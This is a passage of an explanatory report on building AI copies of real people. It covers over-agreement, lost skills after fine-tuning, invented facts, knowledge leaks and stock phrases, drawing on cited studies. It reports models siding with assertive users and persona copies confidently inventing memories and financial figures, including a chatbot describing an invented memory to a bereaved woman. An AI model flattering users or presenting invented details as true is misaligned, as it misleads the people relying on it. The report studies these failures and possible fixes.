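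One simple way to reduce over-agreement is to reword the user's message. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models agreed more with users who seemed more committed to their position, and agreed less when the researchers turned statements into questions. A program could do the same before a message reaches the copy, changing "closing the high street is obviously right" to "is it right to close the high street?" But the copy would then miss how strongly the user feels, which a real friend would notice and respond to.

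Examples and instructions do not always help. Huang gave the simulator real examples of users reacting to a chatbot that took the same stance, but this did not fix its behaviour. *Attractor States* cites a study of conversations between several models in which instructions to debate made the personas less stable.

The other option is training. For ordinary assistants, Shah and colleagues estimate the benefit of training on artificial examples designed to reduce over-agreement at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. *CRPO* (2026) trained a model for role-play, with a method that gives more weight to firm facts about the character. In one example, a user suggests to a struggling street vendor, played by the model, that his work must be quite flexible. The vendor's profile says he has no holidays. The CRPO model answered, "I need to work every day!", while two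 other role-play models agreed with the user.

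## Lost skills and invented facts

Making a model speak as one person can weaken skills it already had. It can also lead the model to describe, in that person's voice, events that never happened. The two problems overlap, because teaching a model new facts about a person can make it less accurate on facts it had already learned.

### How narrow training overwrites general ability

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text:

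loss = −Σ ln p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ)

The sum covers only the words in that text, so if the text contains no arithmetic, the loss stays the same however bad the model becomes at arithmetic. Because the model uses the same weights for many abilities, a change that makes Marta's messages more likely can weaken an unrelated ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), which describes the Chinese video company Kuaishou's models for playing game characters, reports a large loss in one model's ability to call software tools. Kuaishou's researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on dialogues with 25 characters based on a novel. Its overall score on a standard tool-calling test fell from 24.8 to 12.5 out of 100. Accuracy fell only from 76 to 72 per cent on one set of tasks that needed a single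 simple call, but from 93 to 0.5 per cent on tasks that needed several calls at once. Before training, the model recognised 80 per cent of the cases in which none of the available tools suited the request, and afterwards only 9 per cent.

Other researchers found much smaller losses. *RoleCDE* (2026) reports only minor changes in general reasoning after role-play training, apart from a moderate drop for one model on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The best evidence on real individuals comes from the email assistant Panza. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained each model on one person's emails, and the models kept over 98 per cent of the original model's score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The difference may be partly due to the small training sets, only a few hundred emails per person, and partly to the six tests, which don't involve calling tools.

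### Lost skill and faithful ignorance

A persona prompt can lower a model's scores without changing its weights, and sometimes it should. A copy shows faithful ignorance when it gets wrong what the person would get wrong. If Marta never studied chemistry, for example, her copy should fail a chemistry exam.

Accuracy can drop even when the persona is an expert, who should do at least as well as a model with no persona. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested expert personas on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 with the shortest persona descriptions and 66.3 with the longest. One model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, then got it wrong when it answered as a mathematician. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts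 a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. But the effect depends on the model. On a different test, expert personas raised the overall scores of models trained on long chains of reasoning.

Models that should seem ignorant have the opposite problem and know too much. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), a model given a student persona described in negative terms assigned the right answer a probability only 0.0027 (about a quarter of a percentage point) lower than with personas described positively. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. The paper proposes that a second model estimate how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, and that the persona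 use the fact only that often.

An overall score can therefore mislead. The table gives invented results for two copies of Marta on 50 questions that she answered correctly and 50 that she got wrong.

| | Correct where Marta was right (%) | Correct where Marta was wrong (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a persona | 96 | 90 | 93 |
| Copy A | 96 | 10 | 53 |
| Copy B | 70 | 64 | 67 |

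Copy A has the lowest overall score but is the better copy, because almost all the questions it gets wrong are ones Marta also gets wrong. Copy B has lost some of what she knows while keeping knowledge she lacks. None of the studies above separated questions the persona should be able to answer from those it shouldn't, so a drop in their scores shows lost skill only when the persona should have known the answers or when the test involved no persona.

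### Why a copy invents parts of a life

A copy of Marta may contain information she never had, but it will certainly lack some things she knew, such as what she ate at her wedding if she never wrote it down. When asked about something it lacks, the copy can reply that it doesn't know or make up an answer, and fine-tuning on her messages trains it to make one up.

Suppose Marta answers every invitation by naming a day. She names Thursday 50 per cent of the time, Tuesday 30 per cent and Saturday 20 per cent. She chose each day by looking at her calendar, which the model never saw. The model gets the lowest loss by giving the three days the same probabilities. Given a new invitation, it will always name a day, with no sign of doubt, and will match Marta's choice 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). It gives "I don't know" almost no probability because she never wrote it.

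One possible explanation for invented facts, described by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, is that fine-tuning rewards an answer to every training question, whether or not the model has any basis for it. A study summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) fits this explanation, because its fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that their training data had given for unfamiliar facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists further controlled studies in which training a model on facts new to it made it invent more, in both short answers and longer texts.

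In their own experiments, however, Kaplan and colleagues found a different cause, which was learning new facts. They trained a small model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these reached 93 per cent early in training and fell to 78 per cent as the model learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy ended at 96 per cent, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

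The damage depended on the names in the new facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes did almost no damage, even when the model learned a million of them. If the model had only picked up a habit of answering everything, the form of the names should not have mattered. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. A private person's archive is full of new facts about ordinary names, so a copy trained on it may well show the same interference.

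Interference explains errors about things the model used to get right. Rewarded guessing better explains invented memories, such as the windy day a chatbot described to a bereaved woman.

Tests of role-play can miss such inventions. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave five models profiles of roughly 600 words for famous fictional characters and for newly invented ones. In interviews, the two groups of characters scored within 0.07 points of each other on a five-point scale. A good profile can apparently make up for a character's absence from the training data. But the scale measured consistency, manner and conduct, so a copy could score well while inventing any detail that the profile left open.

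### Invented figures in financial summaries

The closest measured parallel comes from finance. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, then had it summarise 240 texts. After training, the share of summaries with an invented sum of money rose from 5.4 per cent to 82.5 per cent. Further training on financial questions and calculations improved the model's arithmetic but raised the share to 90.8 per cent. The 5.4 per cent figure is probably too high, because the detection program sometimes flagged sums that the original model had copied correctly from the source.

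In one case the source gave data-centre revenue growth of 142 per cent but no sums of money. The fine-tuned model's summary gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13 per cent and an operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97 per cent of its summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37 per cent. The model had learned what a financial summary usually contains and supplied it regardless of the source. A copy of Marta could insert a friend's name or a bus number in the same way.

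Li and Liu also trained a separate version on 3,500 examples of the same kind of writing. On all 27 synthetic inputs they inspected, this version repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. The repeated text was mostly true to the source, so a model can repeat itself without inventing anything. This version invented sums in 64.6 per cent of its summaries, but the loops left less text in which it could do so. It seldom fell into these loops with real company reports, which looked less like its training examples.

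There are good reasons to doubt that these rates would carry over to a persona. The training examples were synthetic and uniform, while a person's messages vary much more and should teach a model fewer fixed templates. Li and Liu also had the model always choose the most likely next word, which makes loops and recurring figures more common than random choice does. They tested only one small, old model. However, invented facts are harder to catch in a copy of a person than in a summary, because a reader can check a summary against its source, but often nobody can check a story about Marta's childhood.

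### Knowing what the person could not have known

A copy of a historical person can also wrongly use knowledge from after that person's death. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them who was president of the United States at various times. On questions about the years after the person's death, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 18.7 per cent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 per cent, and GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 2 9B less than 3 per cent each. Some replies both declined and gave an answer. For example, a model playing Marie Curie said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then added that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden.

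Playing a role also made the models less accurate. Without a role, they named every president correctly. In a role, the accuracy of the answers they gave fell by about eight percentage points for three of the four models. Accuracy also fell when the models played living public figures, who would be expected to know the president, so lost skill explains the drop better than faithful imitation of a person's ignorance.

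In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to recognize the limits of a character's knowledge or recognize them and answer anyway. They used 40 characters, half of them real people. They first asked a model whether its character knew of something from a later time or another fictional world. In a separate conversation, they gave it a multiple-choice question about the same thing, whose correct option was to decline to answer.

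| Model | Denied knowing of it (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 |

All six models usually identified the limit, but they still answered 36 to 81 per cent of the questions they should have declined. The format may exaggerate the problem, because a question with four factual options and one refusal looks like an exam question.

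Newer models do better in conversation, according to Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one set of scenes, the prompt contained speech that a game character could not hear, and another character then asked about it. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact, so that lucky guesses would cancel out:

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the twin's fact

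Net use averaged 72 percentage points across 11 open models, but was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Some low results depended on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net use rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the instructions, character description, scene layout and question wording.

The same leak could affect a copy of a real person, because an archive often includes what other people wrote. If Marta's family adds its group chat to her archive, the copy may thank them for a surprise party she doesn't know about yet.

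Knowledge that a copy never mentions can also influence its opinions. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of certain real things, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement. The researchers asked two models 96 questions each, and no persona claimed to know these things. Yet across five models, personas rated real items with favourable reputations 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". Real names may sound better, and the study had no human ratings for comparison. Even so, asking a copy what it knows is clearly not enough to find out what affects its answers.

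### Retrieval and control over the prompt

Retrieval gives a copy facts about the person without storing them in its weights. But Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model made its emails overlap less with what the person had written. The model seemed to reuse old emails too freely, which kept the style but got the content wrong. Also including retrieved emails during training solved this, apparently because the model learned to ignore irrelevant ones.

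Word overlap is only a rough measure of truth, and there is little direct evidence that retrieval prevents invented memories. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) describes a simulated Vincent van Gogh that draws on retrieved memories. The method needs at least 500 pages of biography, and the researchers did not systematically check the character's statements against the facts.

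The evidence is stronger for keeping forbidden knowledge out of the prompt. In Zhang's scenes, the leak stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. A retrieval program for a copy should therefore select passages by date and by who could have seen them, as well as by subject. Filtering the prompt cannot remove what the model learned in training. *TimeCapsule* (2026) proposes small models trained only on text from a given historical period. Such a model has no later events to leak, but with 1.2 billion weights it would probably be much less capable than a modern assistant.

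### Protecting general ability during training

Mixing general material into the training text makes the training loss depend on the model's other abilities too. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), models that learned new facts alongside general instructions largely kept their skills, with minor losses on knowledge tests. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* found that adding even a few familiar facts late in training made models invent facts less often. But text by other people can dilute the voice being copied, as happened with the Tumblr bot Frank.

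Kaplan and colleagues instead added a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the same model:

total loss = loss on the training text + λ × distance from the earlier version's word probabilities

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. But imitating a persona also requires changing word probabilities, so the penalty might preserve the assistant's default voice too. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the penalty on personas.

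Kuaishou's researchers tested a related method on their game characters. They trained the original model, on text it wrote itself, to match the role-play model's word probabilities. The tool-calling score returned to 24.8, and the new model played the characters about as well as the role-play model. It scored 33 per cent on knowledge of the novel's world, compared with 38 for the role-play model and 2 for the original. This is the best evidence that a model can regain a lost skill and keep a persona, though the characters were fictional.

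Small add-ons such as LoRA protect less against lost skills and invented facts than their size suggests. In *PrivacyXray* (2025), LoRA training on short personal facts, such as addresses, noticeably lowered most models' MMLU scores. Li and Liu's models invented their figures after training with LoRA on compressed weights. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA preserved old facts little better than ordinary fine-tuning. Kuaishou's researchers found that LoRA easily picked up the format of the dialogues but hardly any knowledge of the novel's world, unless they trained it so heavily that it overfitted.

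These results are compatible if an add-on protects old facts mainly when it learns few new ones. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained only the attention weights, which relate words to one another. The model kept 93 per cent of its old facts and learned 1 per cent of the new ones. This suggests building a copy with light training for style and retrieval for facts. An add-on also has the advantage that removing it restores the original model exactly.

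### Teaching a copy to say it doesn't know

An instruction in the prompt only partly helps. In Zhang's scenes with foreign speech, stating outright that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 33 percentage points across the open models, but six of the 11 still scored between 39 and 69.

Training might work better. A builder could collect questions whose answers aren't in Marta's archive and pair each with an admission in her voice, such as "couldn't tell you, love, it's gone". If fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did, the copy should learn to admit when it doesn't know. None of these studies tried this on a copy of a real person. A test would have to count needless refusals as well as invented facts, because a copy could avoid inventing anything by always claiming not to remember.

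Even a model trained well to admit that it doesn't remember would sometimes be unfaithful, since the real Marta remembers her wedding. But her family would be less likely to mistake "it's gone" for one of her memories than a description of a meal she never ate.

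## Why language models fall back on stock phrases

If Marta's copy learns to admit that it doesn't remember something, it may use the same words every time, and the words may not be hers. Model phrases like these appear no matter whom a model imitates, and they have three main causes. The settings for choosing words often favour the most likely ones, training on human preferences can make those words even more likely, and a phrase already in a conversation becomes more likely to recur.

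### How much models repeat themselves

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1,130,888 poems by 16 open models. They had language models write 70,680 different prompts, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, so that the wording of any one prompt would not shape the results. The word "light" still appeared in more than 40 per cent of each model's poems. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, models from two different developers began "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

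Each family of models also had its own stock words and phrases. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. One of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66 per cent of its poems. The Ministral models began 17 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models were capable of more variety than this. Each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1 per cent of its rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 per cent of its rhymes, compared with 12 per cent in a collection of human poems. Part of that gap comes from size, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and the share of the top 1 per cent tends to rise as a collection grows.

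Language models also repeat character names in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, about as often as if the model chose among 14 equally common names.

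*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) divided the frequency of a phrase in a model's stories by its frequency in human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, partly because people hardly ever use it. In some models, the pattern "it's not X, it's Y" was only 6.3 times as common as in human text, but it fits any subject, so readers probably see it far more often than the name.

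Ordinary phrases also recur too often. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared eight million words by various models with eight million by people. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and the people 870 times. Out of every 100 four-word sequences, 69 were distinct in the machine text and 89 in the human text. Massaro also examined a "memoir" that ChatGPT wrote in 2022, which contains "as an AI" 110 times in about 31,000 words. In a passage of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the most common three-word phrase occurs 22 times. This comparison favors the human text, since Adams's book is a classic and the memoir comes from a very early version of ChatGPT.

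Model families favour different stock phrases, so a builder can check where a phrase came from by running the same copy on models from two families. If a phrase that Marta never wrote appears with one model but not the other, it almost certainly came from the first model.

### Sharpening when the program picks a word

A model can repeat itself a great deal even if its probabilities are fairly even. Programs that run a language model usually have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities just before the program picks a word:

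new probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and a lower one sharpens them.

Suppose a copy can open its reply in 91 ways. One opening has a probability of 10 per cent, and the other ninety have 1 per cent each. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares every probability, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The first opening gets 0.1² = 0.01 and the others together get 90 × 0.01² = 0.009, so the first opening's new probability is 0.01 / 0.019, or about 53 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, it would be 23 per cent. If the program always picks the most likely option, it uses the first opening every time, even though the others originally had a combined probability of 90 per cent.

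A reader who compares two replies will notice the change even more. The chance that both open the same way, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 1.9 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 28 per cent at 0.5.

Setting the temperature to 1 causes other errors, although it seems like the obvious solution. For the blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on 185,000 web documents and measured its output at several temperatures.

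| Text | Three sentences in a row start with the same word (% of texts) | Contains non-English characters (% of texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, temperature 0.7 | 53.3 | 1.0 |
| Model, temperature 0.8 | 43.8 | 3.2 |
| Model, temperature 0.9 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
| Model, temperature 1.0 | 16.3 | 36.5 |
| Human writing | 17.4 | 0.1 |

At a temperature of 1, the model repeated sentence openings about as often as people do, but more than a third of its texts contained stray characters, such as a Chinese character in an English sentence. Even a 1 in 2,000 chance of a stray character at each step would put at least one in about 39 per cent of 1,000-step texts (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). Lower temperatures remove most of these errors, but also much of the legitimate variety.

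Temperature also cannot correct the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from exactly those probabilities, so if training has made a phrase too likely, it will still appear too often.

### Preference training

Assistant models learn partly from people who compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this training makes a model favor its most likely replies even more, because raters prefer familiar text. They call this preference typicality bias, and cite psychological research in which people liked things more when they had encountered them before or could process them easily.

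They represent the score that a rater gives a reply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and r_true is the reply's real quality. The probability that the base model gives the reply is π_ref(y | x), which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The strength of the bias is α, and ε is an error term that depends only on the prompt.

Training then looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β). The bias contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β), so the trained model's probabilities π* satisfy

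π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ matters. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as a temperature of 1/γ. If α equals β, for example, γ is 2, and the opening that started at 10 per cent rises to 53 per cent with no change in temperature. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would then raise it to 99 per cent.

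This could lead to mode collapse. In the paper's example, a model is asked for a joke about coffee five separate times and gives the same pun each time, in which the coffee goes to the police because it "got mugged".

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the raters found the more typical reply more helpful. α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. Raising a reply's advantage in typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In a further test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

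In these results, preferred text tends to be typical, but familiarity may not be why raters choose it. Clear writing is both easier to predict and more helpful, so raters may be choosing clarity, even when the replies are matched on correctness. In one of the four collections, GPT-4 supplied the preferences instead of people.

The amount of sharpening the bias causes is harder to estimate. The researchers measured α using the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, the measured α of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 200, which gives about 0.003. With β set to 0.1, γ would be about 1.03, and the favourite opening would rise from 10 to only 10.6 per cent. For a ten-token reply, γ would be about 1.6. There is therefore good reason to expect some sharpening, but the measured bias looks too weak to explain stock phrases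 in long replies by itself.

### Which stage of training narrows the output

Preference training is only one of the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a version from each stage. They generated 16 replies to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the changes in variety as percentages of the base model's variety.

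| Models | Training on example replies | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (trained to reason at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (trained to answer directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the variety disappeared while the models learned from example replies, before preference training began. The examples for the Think models came from two other language models. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think model and then learned from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters more than the training method.

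Preference training may still have played an indirect part. The models that generated the examples had themselves been through later training, and a model trained to imitate them can pick up their habits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a case in which researchers traced one such habit, stories featuring a lighthouse and a man called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the data that an open model's developers used after its initial training.

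Studies differ on which stage of training reduces variety the most. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite research in which training on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. In their review, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*) mention an experiment in which preference training narrowed a model's summaries but made no clear difference to how it followed instructions. The stage with the largest loss probably varies from model to model.

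The Olmo results are also better evidence of stock ideas than of stock phrases. On creative writing, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for the Think models, while variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The trained models wrote similar stories in different words. The comparison covered only replies to the same prompt, so it could not detect a phrase that a model uses once in reply to every prompt.

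Preserving variety is not always worth a loss in quality. An automated judge preferred the trained Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety on this task but won only about half of their comparisons.

### Copying from the conversation so far

Sharpening makes the same phrase appear in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, a model also copies its own earlier words, which stay in its input.

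*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) tested this by repeating a sentence in a model's input and measuring how likely the model was to produce it again. The probability rose with the number of repetitions, and it rose more for sentences that were already likely. Stock phrases are especially prone to this effect because they start with a high probability and sharpening makes them appear early.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested two families of models, including models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and found that repeating a sentence ten times significantly raised its probability in all of them. Repeating a single token was enough to start this effect.

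A model might repeat a likely phrase simply because it suits the subject. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) avoided this problem by inserting the word "purple" into conversations where nobody had used it and counting how often the model repeated it in the next 20 seconds. The study tested two models that listen and talk at the same time, and both repeated the word more often when it was inserted more often. When a model got stuck in a loop without this prompting, the word it repeated was usually a short one such as "yeah" or "okay", which it had been using increasingly often before the loop began.

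Researchers have also found parts of the network that do this copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely. If Marta's copy has written "be fair" once, an induction head makes "fair" more likely the next time the copy writes "be".

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) observed these heads while several models talked to each other. In 759 cases where a word had recurred, the word that usually followed it was the model's top prediction 61 per cent of the time. That following word scored on average 3.92 higher than comparable words, which makes it about 50 times as likely (e^3.92). Some of this difference may come from the subject of the conversation, since comparable words can never match perfectly.

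Conversations between models can get stuck in a loop as a result. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models continued each other's text from a starting sentence, with no instructions. Many conversations became repetitive, after which each model kept producing text similar to what it had just received. A limit of 50 tokens per turn often cut sentences short, which may have contributed to the repetition. A person chatting with a copy keeps adding new words, which makes a complete loop less likely, but the copy's stock phrases still accumulate.

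Sampling settings also affect self-copying. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found strong self-reinforcement when the program always picked the most likely word, and a much weaker effect when it picked at random. A low temperature can therefore make a stock phrase more common at the start and then help it persist.

Why models copy at all is less certain. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on the training text and the other on the network that results from training. In one experiment it cites, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. Both kinds of explanation may be right. People repeat words within a text, so a network that learns to copy predicts human writing better. But when the network copies its own output, it reinforces its own patterns, and uniform training text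 can make this much worse, as the looping financial summaries showed.

### Banning phrases

The most direct remedy is to forbid the phrases. Paech and colleagues report that an instruction in the prompt has only a limited effect and can backfire by drawing the model's attention to the forbidden words. Blocking tokens is worse because it also blocks other words. For example, "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", so banning that token bans every word that starts with it. When the researchers blocked 8,000 phrases this way, the quality of Gemma 3 12B's writing fell to 28 out of 100.

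Their Antislop Sampler waits until a whole forbidden phrase has appeared. It then returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and picks again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0 to 1. At 0.1, the token becomes a tenth as likely, so the phrase can still appear where nothing else fits. At full strength, the sampler removed all 8,000 phrases and slightly raised GPT-5's ratings of the writing. But returning to earlier points cut the model's speed by 69 to 96 per cent, so a reply took 3 to 25 times as long.

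To avoid this delay, Paech and colleagues also trained the model not to start the phrases. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", their method makes "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely than "Elara" and penalises changes to the scores of other words. The training removed 83 to 92 per cent of the listed phrases and changed writing quality by less than 1 per cent. A standard preference-training method removed 80 to 82 per cent and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. The sampler needs access to the model's probabilities and the training needs access to its weights, so neither works with an ordinary chatbot.

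Removing the listed phrases may also lead a model to overuse others. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned a model's most common names, it began to overuse different ones. The share of names found in official name registers also fell by more than half, because the model responded to the ban by inventing names. Paech and colleagues' suppression scores count only listed phrases, so they cannot detect this kind of substitution.

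Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a running count. Their program has the model write a story with placeholders instead of names, then asks it for five possible sets of names with a probability for each. It chooses set i with a probability proportional to

p̂ᵢ × exp(−λsᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the model's stated probability, sᵢ measures how common the names already are in the model's stories, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent, and the names remained nearly as natural as before. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which alone reduced repetition by 89 per cent. The method needs three requests per story instead of one, but it works with any chatbot.

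For a copy of a real person, the count should penalise only the excess over the person's own rate, so that real habits survive.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The request for several sets of names uses Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for mode collapse. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than one joke, and a program picks one of the five. If a model always gives its most likely answer, a request for one joke produces the most likely joke, but a request for five produces the most likely list, which usually contains five different jokes.

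Human raters compared pairs of texts produced in three ways, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking the model for more than one joke. Asking for probabilities as well seems to have made more difference for poems and stories. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method increased variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times on an automatic measure, compared with asking for one answer.

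An independent test was less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 20 answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 56 per cent for coverage of the possible answers, while a plain request for all of them scored 67 per cent. A builder could therefore start by asking for a simple list, and ask for probabilities only if they help.

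Someone who needs one reply has to pay for five. Smaller models also wrote somewhat worse when they had to produce several answers at once, and larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as they did.

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing personas when they gave models descriptions of participants in a persuasion study, in which one person asked another to donate to a charity. With Verbalized Sampling, the simulated people donated amounts more like those of the real participants, and they sometimes resisted or changed their minds. Their language was still more complex than real people's. But more varied answers are not necessarily closer to each person's own, as the survey copies showed.

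### Penalties for repeated words

Many programs can lower the score of any word that has already appeared in the text. This counteracts self-copying and takes almost no extra computation. But Fan, Ma and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty*, point out that such penalties also suppress words that a text needs to repeat, such as names and "the". When they put a penalty into training instead, the model avoided it by switching to rare words, and its text became fragmented.

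Fan and colleagues instead compare each word's count with the count expected from ordinary text. Their formula multiplies a word's probability by 0.23 if the word was expected once in 100 words but has appeared ten times, and by 0.98 if it was expected 50 times and has appeared 51 times. They tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion weights that they had deliberately trained until it kept producing nearly the same text. The method reduced the repetition of word pairs from 0.073 to almost zero. They have not yet shown that it helps a model that was working normally.

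This kind of penalty can't prevent a phrase from appearing once in every conversation, because the program counts only the words in the current text. A copy can open each new chat with the same greeting and never incur a penalty.

### Training towards human variety

A model fine-tuned on human writing should, in principle, learn how often people use each phrase. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this. They define a collision as two independent replies to the same prompt being identical. If p is the distribution of human replies and q is the model's, the difference in their chances of a collision has a limit:

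|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q) measures how much worse the model predicts human replies than a perfect model would. As KL(p‖q) approaches zero, the model's replies must approach human replies in variety.

Mode collapse in a language model isn't permanent, because fine-tuning can reverse it. In tests on three large surveys, three of four small models had typical collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with enough data brought all four close to the human rate. On computer programs, some models started out too varied, and fine-tuning corrected that too.

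Survey answers are short, however, and the guarantee is of little use for long texts because KL adds up over every word. If the model falls short by only 0.01 per word, then after 100 words the limit on the difference between collision rates is 1, which is already the largest difference possible.

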